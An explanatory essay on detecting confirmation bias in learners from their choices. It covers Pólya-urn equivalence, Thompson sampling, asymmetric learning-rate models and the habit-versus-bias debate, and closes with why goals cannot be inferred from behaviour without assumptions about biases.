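Suppose neither of Nora's apps is ever right. She misreads each failed forecast as a success with probability m, the success rate she currently expects from that app. If she starts with a flat prior, Beta(1,1), then m is 1/2 on her first try of an app. If she perceives a success, m rises to 2/3. She therefore perceives successes on both of her first two tries of that app with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

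Nora's perceived results follow a process called Pólya's urn, which Pemantle (2007) describes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If red stands for a perceived success, the share of red balls in the urn always equals her m.

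In Pólya's urn, the probability of a sequence of colours depends on how many of each colour it contains but not on their order. Red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and so does black then red. De Finetti's theorem is that any endless sequence with this property has the same probabilities as one produced by picking a success rate at random from some distribution and then generating independent results at that rate.

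*Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that the distribution in the first stage for Pólya's urn is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, it is Beta(1,1), which is also Nora's prior. The chance of two successes in two tries confirms this. That chance is the average of θ², or 1/3, if the rate θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but it would be 1/4 if the rate were fixed at 1/2.

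The first stage need not actually happen. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of drawing from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. The two-stage description represents what a person knows about the urn, even though nobody picked its composition at random. Likewise, nobody picked a success rate at random for Nora's apps, which always fail. But what she perceives has the same probabilities as what an unbiased person would see if the success rates of that person's apps were drawn at random from Nora's prior.

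After any perceived history, the unbiased person's next result is a success with probability m, because her prior describes how the rates vary. Nora perceives a success with the same probability because of her distortion. Each app has its own urn, and her choice determines which urn supplies the next result. The theorem's induction then applies as before, so the two people produce the same logs with the same probabilities.

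Nora would not notice anything wrong either. On average she perceives successes exactly as often as she expects, even though both apps are always wrong.

This distortion meets only the first of the two conditions that define confirmation bias. She misreads a failure with probability m, which meets the required minimum of γm with γ = 1. But the second condition requires the chance of recognising a failure to shrink faster than 1 − m as she approaches certainty, and here it is exactly 1 − m. The chance that her first n perceived results are all successes is 1/(n+1), which falls to zero as n grows, so she avoids the strict form of the confirmation trap. If she keeps using A, her estimate of its accuracy settles at a random value between 0 and 1. Pemantle notes that economists call this kind of outcome lock-in.

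A distortion that meets both conditions can make one order of perceived results more likely than another. Suppose the apps always fail and Nora has the smallest distortion with γ = 0.5, C = 1 and p = 2, as in the earlier examples. She perceives a success and then a failure with probability 0.083, but a failure and then a success with probability 0.139. For an unbiased person whose apps have stable success rates, the two orders are equally likely. An observer who saw the perceived results could therefore detect this distortion, but the observer doesn't see them. It remains unknown whether enough of the difference carries over to the choices for the observer to detect it there.

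### People who share an environment

In the Pólya example, the unbiased explanation works only if success rates vary at random. An observer with a single log cannot rule this out, because the apps in Nora's town could have any rates. Having many logs doesn't help either if each person lives in a different town and the rates vary between towns as the prior describes. Biechy and colleagues similarly note that if environments can vary without restriction, a biased population can look exactly like an unbiased one in different environments.

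If everyone lives in the same town and uses the same two apps, the unbiased explanation is harder to fit, because a single pair of success rates must match all the logs. The table gives the probability that a person with flat beliefs opens A on each of the first three mornings.

| Person | Apps | Probability of "A, A, A" |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, as in the Pólya example | Never right | 5/36, or 13.9% |
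| Unbiased | Rates vary at random between people | 5/36, or 13.9% |
| Unbiased | Both right on half of days, for everyone | 13/96, or 13.5% |
| Unbiased | Never right | 1/24, or 4.2% |

If everyone shares one environment, the third row is the closest fit the unbiased explanation allows. An unbiased person opens A on both of the first two mornings with probability (1 + θ)/6, where θ is A's success rate. Biased people do so with probability 1/4, so the two match only if θ = 1/2. With that value, the unbiased explanation's prediction is off by about a third of a percentage point by the third morning. An observer who saw three mornings per person would need tens of thousands of people to detect this difference.

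Longer logs make the difference easier to see. Each biased person behaves as if her two apps had their own randomly chosen rates, one of which is higher. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that when one option is better, the share of a Thompson sampler's choices going to it approaches 100%. About half of the biased people therefore end up opening A almost every morning, and the rest open B, although they all have the same two useless apps. Unbiased people in this town would split their mornings evenly, according to a theorem in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021). Every failure makes the app they just used less attractive, so they keep returning to the other one.

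The same divergence occurs under a distortion that meets both conditions. In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, 4,000 biased agents had the same prior and the same four options. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of them were locked into an option that succeeds 50% of the time, while the others had left it. Nearly all unbiased agents with the same prior and options end up choosing the best one, which succeeds 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues suggest that observing many users in one environment might reveal the environment and classify most of the users, but they have not tested this.

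But unbiased people can drift apart too. Kalvit and Zeevi also consider two options, A and B, that always succeed. The number of times an unbiased Thompson sampler chooses A in n rounds is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n. Each success makes the chosen option look better, and she rarely tries the other one often enough to learn that it is just as good. So some people will use A nine times out of ten, and others B, without misreading anything.

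This can happen even when the options are not exactly equal. It takes roughly 1/d² tries to distinguish two options whose success rates differ by d, so two apps whose accuracy differs by less than about ten percentage points are hard to tell apart over 90 mornings, and unbiased people may differ in which one they choose.

With enough people and long enough logs, an observer can look at how the population divides between A and B. Unbiased people with two equally good options end up with every possible mixture of the two. In the Pólya example, most people end up using only A or only B.

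An observer cannot detect a static distortion by comparing people in a shared environment if they all have it to the same degree, because they all behave like unbiased people in one other town. If only some people have the distortion, the observer can compare how large the gap between the options seems to each group. A static distortion multiplies this gap by u − v, which lies between −1 and 1, so it can shrink or reverse the gap but cannot widen it. Suppose some people choose as if A were right 30 percentage points more often than B, while others choose as if B were right 15 points more often than A. If one of these groups is unbiased, it must be the first, because its gap is larger.

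### Known success rates

The unbiased counterpart in the theorem needs different success rates to make the same choices, so an observer who knows the true rates can rule that person out. In the Pólya example, knowing the rates helps within three choices. If the observer knows that both apps always fail, the log "A, A, A" is 3.3 times as probable for the biased person as for an unbiased one.

Even rough knowledge of the rates can be enough to tell a biased person from an unbiased one. Suppose every weather app in Nora's region is right on 80% to 95% of days. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the apps would seem to her to be right on only 63% to 72% of days. No app in the region is right that rarely, so no unbiased person there could produce her distribution of choices.

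The observer may still need a very long log to see this, because they have to work out from Nora's choices how good each app seems to her. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that a single learner's choices can reveal how much worse one option is than another, because a person gives up on a very poor option sooner than on a slightly poor one. Their methods assume that the observer knows the learner's choice rule and that the learner sees her results accurately. If the learner had a static distortion instead, the same reasoning would recover the gaps between effective rates, which the observer could then compare with the true gaps.

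Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy of any such method. The smallest error a method can guarantee shrinks only with the square root of the number of times the learner tried the poor option. A good learner soon stops trying that option, and so leaves little evidence of how they see it. If the number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, halving the smallest guaranteed error requires raising the number of rounds to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

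In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover only the learner's beliefs, not the true rates. For a family of choice rules similar to Thompson sampling, they use the probability that the learner chooses each option to derive how much better she believes one is than another. The observer must be able to estimate these probabilities in every round, which is difficult with a single log. The method also becomes unreliable once the learner nearly always chooses the same option, because many different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of her beliefs would not reveal a static distortion, since her unbiased counterpart has the same beliefs.

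### Known priors

Knowing the prior does not help detect a static distortion either, because both people already have the same prior in the theorem. Knowing it is more useful in the Pólya example. If people start at Beta(8,2), expecting an accuracy of 80%, the biased ones behave as if the accuracy of their apps varied around 80%, even though the apps never work. The unbiased explanation then requires the apps in different towns to vary in just this way. An observer who knows both the prior and how the apps really vary can test that explanation.

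An observer who does not know the prior has to consider more unbiased explanations. In the shared town, unbiased people with flat beliefs opened A on the first three mornings at most 13.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the biased people. But unbiased people who start with Beta(0.5, 0.5), a prior that favours very good and very bad apps, also do so 13.9% of the time if both apps are right on half of days. These two groups still differ on other logs, such as "A, B, A", which has a probability of 11.1% for the biased people and 10.4% for the unbiased ones. The observer therefore has to compare whole distributions of logs, not just how often people stay with A.

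### Other choice rules

The theorem holds for any choice rule that the two people share, but the signs of bias in a shared environment depend on the rule. If Thompson samplers come to favor different options, that suggests bias, because unbiased ones would keep exploring until they found the best option. But people who always choose the option with the highest average so far can settle permanently on different options even if they read every result correctly.

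*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) calls such people unbiased because they take their averages at face value. It models a sequence of people who each choose once after seeing the results of earlier choices, and who together behave like one person who never explores. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews proofs that people in this model often get stuck on a poor option, even if they start with many observations of each option or are slightly optimistic or pessimistic. An observer who assumed these people were Thompson samplers might conclude they had a confirmation bias.

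Other learners choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as they try it more often. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that these learners divide their choices evenly between two equally good options, whatever the success rate. An uneven split between two options that the observer knows to be equal would therefore be much stronger evidence of a distortion in these learners than in Thompson samplers. The version of a rule can also matter. Under some variants of Thompson sampling, the number of times a learner tries a poor option can grow arbitrarily slowly, according to *Thompson sampling* (2026).

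Some sensible decision rules produce choices that reveal almost nothing about a person's biases. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who tries the options at random for a fixed period and then stays with whichever did best. Suppose Nora flips a coin each morning in January to choose an app, then opens the same one every day from February. Her January choices don't depend on the forecasts, and her later choices show only which app seemed better to her, not how much better or whether she read the results correctly.

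Much of the research on inferring what a learner wants avoids these difficulties by assuming that her mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) models a learner whose average loss per round falls to zero, or whose choices approach a rule that favours better options. It proves that some methods can then infer her preferences and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A person in the confirmation trap violates the first assumption because her losses never shrink. An observer who assumes that her mistakes fade will mistake the option she is trapped on for the one she prefers.

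## Estimating confirmation bias from choices and feedback

The impossibility theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know how Nora's forecasts turned out. Suppose the observer now has those results. Researchers have recorded both choices and results in many experiments, and have concluded that people learn more from results that confirm their choices. They disagree about how much of this apparent bias would also show up in an unbiased person or a person with a habit.

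### Learning rates for good and bad news

The standard tool is Q-learning, a model in which a person keeps one number for each option, its Q-value, as an estimate of how well that option pays. When a result r arrives (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), she moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (r − old Q)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive for good news and negative for bad news. The learning rate ranges from 0, where she ignores the result, to 1, where she forgets everything before it. To look for bias, researchers allow up to four learning rates, with separate rates for good and bad news about the chosen option and about the rejected one. Good news about the chosen option and bad news about the rejected one both confirm the choice.

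A softmax rule turns the estimates into choices. With two options, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−b(Q_A − Q_B))), where b measures how closely the person's choices follow her estimates. If b is 0, she chooses at random, and if b is very large, she almost always takes the option with the higher estimate.

Suppose Nora now learns each evening whether each forecast was right. Both apps start at 0.5 and b is 5. She opens A, which is wrong, while B is right. If all her learning rates are 0.3, A falls to 0.35, B rises to 0.65, and she opens A the next morning with probability 18%. If she learns at 0.3 from confirming news but only at 0.1 from disconfirming news, A falls to 0.45, B rises to 0.55, and the probability is 38%. If A had been right and B wrong, the probability would have been 82% with either set of learning rates.

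Nora is therefore about twice as likely to open A again after the failure with the bias as without it. But an unbiased Nora whose learning rates were all 0.1 would also have a 38% chance of returning to A. She would react just as weakly to good news, with a 62% chance of opening A after a success, so the observer needs many choices after both kinds of news to distinguish the two cases. For each setting of the parameters, a computer multiplies the probabilities of all the choices Nora made. This product is the likelihood, and the fitted parameters are the ones that make it largest. Researchers usually report the negative of its logarithm, so a lower number means a better fit.

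The true success rates appear nowhere in this calculation. Nor does the fit show whether Nora underweights bad news or misreads it.

### The 2017 experiments

*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with 20 people each. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, and each choice won or lost a point. In the first experiment they saw only the result of the symbol they chose, while in the second they also saw the result the other symbol would have given.

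Each person made 192 choices over two sessions, each with four pairs of symbols and 24 choices per pair. In one pair, both symbols won half the time. In two pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last pair, the chances were 83% and 17%, and they swapped without warning after 12 choices.

In the first experiment, people learned faster from wins than from losses. This could reflect optimism or confirmation bias, and the second experiment separated the two. Participants again learned faster from good news about the symbol they chose, but they learned faster from bad news about the one they rejected. Palminteri and colleagues therefore described the pattern as confirmation bias rather than a general preference for good news.

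The estimated bias was large. Palminteri and colleagues split the participants in the second experiment into a more biased and a less biased half. They measured bias as the difference between the confirming and disconfirming learning rates, divided by their sum. This measure averaged 0.72 in the more biased half, which corresponds to learning about six times as fast from confirming news as from disconfirming news, and 0.36 in the other half, or about twice as fast.

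A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so Palminteri and colleagues compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. The BIC is twice the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter, equal to the logarithm of the number of choices. A model with one rate for confirming news and another for disconfirming news scored 155.0, compared with 162.0 for the model with four separate rates and 179.1 for a model with a single rate.

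In both experiments, people with a larger fitted bias also settled more firmly on one of two equally good symbols and made fewer correct choices after the chances swapped.

"Confirmation" here means confirming the choice a person has just made, whether or not she believed in it strongly. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments that support this reading. The bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenter told them what to choose.

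### A Bayesian who looks biased

The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that fitted learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across tasks and species. But if the model itself produces the asymmetry, repeating the analysis on more data will not expose the error. Godara tested whether the model does this by fitting it to simulated people who were unbiased by design, updating by Bayes' rule and choosing optimally. The fitted learning rates still showed a confirmation bias.

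A Bayesian learns more slowly as she sees more results. Suppose she starts with a flat belief and has seen t results from an option, s of them successes. Her estimate is (s+1)/(t+2). One more success raises it to (s+2)/(t+3), and one more failure lowers it to (s+1)/(t+3). Either way, the estimate moves 1/(t+3) of the way to the new result. Nora's first success with A moved her estimate from 0.50 to 0.67, a third of the way to 1. The failure that followed moved it back to 0.50, a quarter of the way to 0.

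A Bayesian with a flat prior is a Q-learner whose learning rate is the same for good and bad news but falls with experience, from 1/3 for the first result to 1/26 for the twenty-fourth. The standard model keeps each learning rate constant, so it cannot describe such a learner correctly.

To see why the error looks like confirmation bias, suppose Nora rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 after 23 mornings. She always opens whichever app she rates higher. The next morning, A is wrong and B is right.

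| Learner | Learning rate for this news | New estimates of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, constant rate | 0.3 | 0.42 and 0.58 | B |
| Biased, constant rates | 0.1 | 0.54 and 0.46 | A |
| Bayesian | 1/26 | 0.58 and 0.42 | A |

The biased learner and the Bayesian both stay with A, the biased learner because she discounts disconfirming news and the Bayesian because any single result now carries little weight. If the fitted model cannot lower its learning rates over time, it can reproduce the Bayesian's choices by giving disconfirming news a lower rate than confirming news.

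Godara's mathematical analysis follows the gap between the two estimates when both options succeed with the same probability p. Let D be half the average squared gap. For an unbiased learner with learning rate α who sees both results, one more round changes D as follows:

new D = (1 − α)² × old D + p(1 − p)α²

The first term shrinks the gap, because the options are equally good and the estimates tend towards the same value. The second term widens it by chance. For a Bayesian with p = 0.5, D rises to 0.031 after two rounds and then falls slowly, to 0.009 after 24. Early luck gives one option a lead, and later results change the estimates too little to overturn it quickly. A constant confirmation bias instead reduces switching by keeping the two estimates far apart.

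This may also explain a puzzling result from earlier simulations, in which learners with a confirmation bias earned more than unbiased ones. Those simulations kept learning rates constant. Godara's analysis suggests that the bias helped because it reduced switching, and that a falling learning rate would have done the same without any bias.

### Refitting the human data

Godara then fitted four models to data from Palminteri and colleagues' participants. The table gives the average scores.

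| Model | Free parameters | Negative log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| One constant learning rate | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirmation (two rates) | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
| Full (four rates) | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model has the best BIC on average and for the largest number of participants. But the confirmation model predicts the choices better. The scores imply 24 choices per fit, so the confirmation model gives a typical choice a probability of about 75%, compared with 67% for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model has the better BIC only because it has two fewer parameters, which lowers its penalty by 6.4 points.

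That saving matters a lot with so few choices. When Palminteri and colleagues fitted all 192 choices together, the confirmation model beat the model with a single constant rate by 24 BIC points. In Godara's refit, it beat the same model by only 1.3 points. A short record favours simple models because the gains from describing each choice better add up over fewer choices.

The average scores of the Bayesian and confirmation models also differ by only 1.2 points, while the standard deviation between people is above 10 for every model. Since each model was fitted to the same people, a proper comparison would use the difference between the two models' scores for each person. The averages do not show how consistent that difference is across people.

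The comparison with a single constant learning rate is stronger evidence against the Bayesian explanation. If people's learning rates fell as 1/(t+3), the Bayesian model should predict their choices better than a constant rate does. It predicts them slightly worse on average, although it has one parameter fewer. However, Godara found that the fitted Bayesian model reproduced people's low rate of switching, which the unbiased constant-rate model did not.

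The formula 1/(t+3) also assumes a flat prior and success rates that never change. In the original experiment, the success rates did change for one of the four pairs, and a Bayesian who suspected this would keep a higher learning rate than the formula gives. Godara suggests that a mixture of falling learning rates and some bias may describe people better than a purely Bayesian model, and that allowing for falling rates would reduce the estimated bias.

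### A test with a new option

Godara proposes an experiment in which a Bayesian and a biased learner should choose differently. Suppose both of Nora's apps are right half the time and she has come to prefer A. If she is Bayesian, her estimate of A will be close to 0.5 after enough mornings. If her learning rate is 0.3 for confirming news and 0.1 for disconfirming news, her estimate will hover around 0.75, because she gives good news about A three times as much weight as bad news.

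The experimenter introduces app C, which is right on 65% of days, and lets Nora learn about it separately. She then has to choose between A and C. A Bayesian learner should usually choose C, while a biased learner should usually choose A. C's success rate has to lie between the two models' estimates of A's success rate, so the experimenter must fit both models before introducing C.

If Nora learns about C by choosing it freely during training, she may overrate it too. With the same learning rates, her estimate of C would settle near 0.85, and she would choose C, as the Bayesian does. Telling her when to open C might avoid this, since people showed no bias in the experiments on free and forced choices when their choices were forced.

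Godara calculated what the fitted models predict for this test but did not run it on people. Even if people chose A, habit could also explain the choice. An experimenter could partly avoid that problem by offering a choice between B, the rejected app, and a new app that is right on 40% of days. The biased learner's estimate of B would stay around 0.25, so she should prefer the new app, while the Bayesian should prefer B. A habit of opening A would not affect that choice, though practice with the new app might create a habit of opening it.

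### Habit as a rival explanation

A habit of repeating choices can also look like confirmation bias, as Katahira showed in 2018. If the fitted model doesn't include habit, the learning rates have to account for the repetition. A low learning rate for disconfirming feedback fits the repetition well, because it makes the person slow to leave an option.

To separate the two, *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) uses a hybrid model that contains both. Each option has a Q-value and a choice trace between 0 and 1, which records how often and how recently the person chose it. After each choice, the chosen option's trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The softmax rule then uses the sum of b times the difference between the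 Q-values and φ times the difference between the traces, where φ is a habit parameter.

Suppose Nora rates both apps equally, her traces start at 0, and she opens A three mornings in a row. With τ = 0.3, A's trace rises to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. With φ = 1.5, she opens A on the fourth morning with probability 73%, whatever the forecasts were. If τ is 1, the traces depend only on her latest choice.

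In 2017, Palminteri and colleagues tested a model with habit, and it scored 10 BIC points worse than the confirmation model. But its habit term depended only on the latest choice. Sugawara and Katahira ran a similar task online, with 143 people in each feedback condition. When they fitted learning rates alone, they found a clear confirmation bias. The bias shrank but remained when they added a habit based on the latest choice. When they also included earlier choices, it was no longer detectable.

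The online task gave people only 1.5 seconds to choose, which may have encouraged habitual responses. The 2017 participants had no time limit, and Sugawara and Katahira's reanalysis of their choices was less clear. The bias again disappeared in the experiment with feedback on the chosen symbol only, but in the experiment with feedback on both symbols it became much smaller and remained statistically significant (p = 0.03). Sugawara and Katahira's conclusion that mainly habit governed the choices may be right, but the second result does not rule out a bias.

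Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). It covers nine experiments from four papers, with 363 people and 126,192 choices, including data from critics of the original finding. Adding a gradual habit to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained in the combined data and in most of the individual experiments. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2025), Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri accept that people have both the bias and the habit, and compare how useful each would be to a learner.

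### What recovery tests establish

Both sides in this dispute tested their methods on simulated people. In parameter recovery, researchers simulate choices from a model with known parameters, fit the same model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the known values. Palminteri and colleagues did this in 2017 and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 between the two. They also simulated people with equal learning rates and found no bias in the estimates.

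This check shows that the parameters can be estimated reasonably well from the data if the model is correct, but it doesn't test whether the model is correct. The simulated unbiased people had constant learning rates and no habits, so the check could not reveal the errors that Godara and Katahira found. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent error, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate of the bias were exactly 0.05 too high.

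Model recovery tests whether model comparison can identify the right model. Researchers simulate people from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each simulated person, and check whether the comparison selects the model that generated the choices. Sugawara and Katahira tried this with models of bias, habit and both together. The comparison selected the true model in every case but one. When the simulated people had both a confirmation bias and a habit, and saw the results of both options, it did not single out the hybrid model. Palminteri attributes this combination of bias and habit to real people in his reply.

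Even perfect model recovery shows only that a method can distinguish the candidate models from one another. None of Sugawara and Katahira's models has a falling learning rate, so their test cannot show how the method would classify a Bayesian learner.

### A correction for false bias

The hybrid model can itself produce a false bias, as Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) found in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*. They fitted a model with a gradual habit but no bias to each participant's data from ten experiments. They simulated many records from each fitted model and analysed them with the hybrid model. This analysis showed a bias in nearly every experiment, although none of the simulated people had one.

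Part of the error comes from the usual fitting method, which includes prior assumptions about the parameters. The prior on the habit parameter is centred on zero, so it lowers the estimate of a strong habit. The fitted learning rates then account for the remaining repetition. Fitting without these priors reduced the false bias but did not remove it. In simulations of the 2017 task with both results shown, the false bias remained detectable until each person had made about 7,000 choices, whereas most experiments use 200 to 400.

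A strong habit of repeating choices produces a large false confirmation bias, while a tendency to alternate produces only a small error in the opposite direction. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated a population that tended on average to avoid repeating choices, and fitting the hybrid model still produced a confirmation bias.

To solve this, they measured the false bias. For each experiment, they simulated 1,001 records per participant from the model with habit and no bias, then fitted the hybrid model to every record. The fits show how large an average bias to expect if people have only habits. The bias estimated from the real choices counts as evidence of a real bias only if it is larger than nearly all of these simulated averages.

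Five of the ten experiments passed when bias was measured as the difference between the learning rates, and four passed when that difference was divided by their sum. Three passed on both measures, including the 2017 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that showed participants both results. Their other experiment and the two online ones by Sugawara and Katahira failed on both. A failure does not show that the participants were unbiased, because a small experiment can miss a modest bias. Across all ten experiments together, the bias was larger than habit alone would produce, with the confirming learning rate about 0.1 higher than the disconfirming one.

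The behavioural signs researchers have used to support the fitted learning rates are less reliable. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that simulated people with a habit and no confirmation bias also settle on one of two equally good options and adapt slowly when the options' reward probabilities swap. A preference for a risky option over a safe one with the same average payoff would distinguish bias from habit, since habit favours the safe option. But in their simulations this preference appeared only when the bias was stronger than they estimated in people.

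These results make it unlikely that habit explains the whole bias, but Godara's objection remains. The simulated people in this test have constant learning rates, and Godara's comparison leaves out habit, so neither covers people who learn as Bayesians and also tend to repeat their choices. Such people might produce some or all of the remaining difference of 0.1. Researchers could check this with the existing data by simulating them and fitting the hybrid model to their choices.

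## Telling a bias from an unusual goal

The learning-rate models assume that participants wanted to win points. But Nora may want something other than the most accurate forecast, as she did when a soaking bothered her ten times as much as carrying an umbrella. An observer who doesn't know what she wants may mistake a sensible way of pursuing an unusual goal for a bias. Even if the observer knows her goal, the same choice may be a sensible response to unusual news that the observer doesn't know she has received.

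### Splitting a choice into a goal and a method

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much she wants it. The planner, which contains all her rationality and all her biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in each situation. An observer trying to work out what she wants sees only the policy.

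Suppose app A is more accurate than B, and Nora opens A every morning. Several combinations of a goal and a planner produce this policy.

| What Nora wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate forecast | Takes the option she values most | Opens A |
| The less accurate forecast | Takes the option she values least | Opens A |
| To look at A's weather maps | Takes the option she values most | Opens A |
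| Nothing in particular | Opens A whatever she wants | Opens A |

A person who perfectly pursues one goal acts exactly like a person who perfectly defeats the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

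This argument assumes that the observer knows the environment and can predict all of the person's choices. The difficulty is therefore separate from the equivalence that arises when the environment is unknown, and comparing the two apps over the long run would not remove it. Even if B turned out to be better, Nora might want accuracy and excuse A's failures, or she might just like A's maps.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every reward changes no choice, which is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order. The second is that two different goals can lead to the same action in one environment. An observer can tell those goals apart by watching the person in other environments, but this assumes that she chooses optimally. If the observer doesn't know how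 she turns goals into choices, watching her in more environments adds behaviour to explain without separating her goal from her biases.

The ambiguity matters when an assistant acts on the goal it infers. Suppose the assistant opens an app for Nora each morning, and either A is worth 1 to her and B −1, or the reverse. If it always opens A and she wanted B, she loses 2 every morning compared with opening B, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average under either goal, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever the assistant does, there is some goal under which the loss is at least half of the largest possible amount.

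### Why simplicity does not select the true goal

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Explaining Nora's log by saying that she wants bad forecasts and always fails to get them seems contrived, so this preference might seem to rule that explanation out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They argue as follows:

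1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. According to this pair, she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
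3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic pair is probably more complex, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to include how much the number changes what each person will pay, and why it seems to matter more for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that the policy does not contain all of this information, since Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They can't prove the step because nobody has a precise definition of a realistic pair, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

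The case of the opposite goal does not depend on this conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function in the true pair and have the planner reverse the sign again before it plans, the new pair produces the same choices, and its program is only slightly longer.

A slight difference in length can still matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit halves a pair's probability. A program ten digits longer is therefore about a thousand times less probable. But the true pair isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one, since reversing both signs of the false pair produces the true one. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew that pair.

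People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. For example, an observer might assume that Nora would rather stay dry.

### Assuming the form of the mistakes

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often, as in the softmax rule. This assumption allows for random slips but not for repeated mistakes in the same direction. If Nora makes the same mistake every day, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she likes the result.

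Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead assume that the observer knows which biases the person might have and what form each one takes. The person may hold false beliefs or discount hyperbolically, which means that rewards become so much more attractive as they get close that she abandons her plans. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer her goals and biases together.

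Suppose Omar assigns a value of 11 to a meal at a café and 4 to a doughnut. The café is 20 minutes from his home. One doughnut shop is five minutes from his home, and another is ten minutes away on the road to the café. He discounts by dividing each value by one plus the delay, counted in five-minute steps. At home, the meal is worth 11/5 = 2.2 to him, a doughnut from the near shop 4/2 = 2.0, and one from the far shop 4/3 = 1.3, so he sets out for the café. When he reaches the far shop, a doughnut is worth 4 and the meal 11/3 = 3.7, so he buys a doughnut.

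If Omar had simply wanted a doughnut, he would have gone to the near shop. An observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting and random slips can therefore tell from his route that he planned to eat at the café and gave in on the way. If Omar does this every day for a month, an observer who considers only random slips will conclude that he especially likes the far shop's doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues also showed people the same kinds of choices and asked them to infer what the person choosing wanted. Like the model, they attributed some of the choices to systematic mistakes. This suggests that the model's assumptions resemble those people make about each other, though both sets of assumptions could be wrong.

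Listing the possible biases in advance risks leaving out the one a person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They still needed an assumption to exclude absurd pairs of planner and goals. In one version, the observer knows the person's goals in some tasks and learns her planner from those. In the other, the learned planner starts out close to optimal.

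In tests on simulated people, learning the planner led to better inferences about goals than assuming the wrong bias did. But to make the planner learnable, Shah and colleagues had to replace exact planning with an approximation, which reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and found that an observer who modelled the bias correctly could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. But treating a systematically biased person as rational apart from random mistakes could be worse than ignoring her choices altogether.

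Omar's walk shows how a bias can help an observer infer what someone values. Suppose the observer knows how Omar discounts and that a doughnut is worth 4 to him, but not what the meal is worth. Omar sets out for the café only if the meal is worth more than 10, and he gives in at the far shop only if the meal is worth less than 12, so his walk places the meal's value between 10 and 12. Someone who did not discount would go to the café whenever the meal was worth more than 4, so their walk there would show only that its value was above 4.

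Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that learners' mistakes fade with experience. This assumption also excludes many absurd pairs, but it excludes people in the confirmation trap too.

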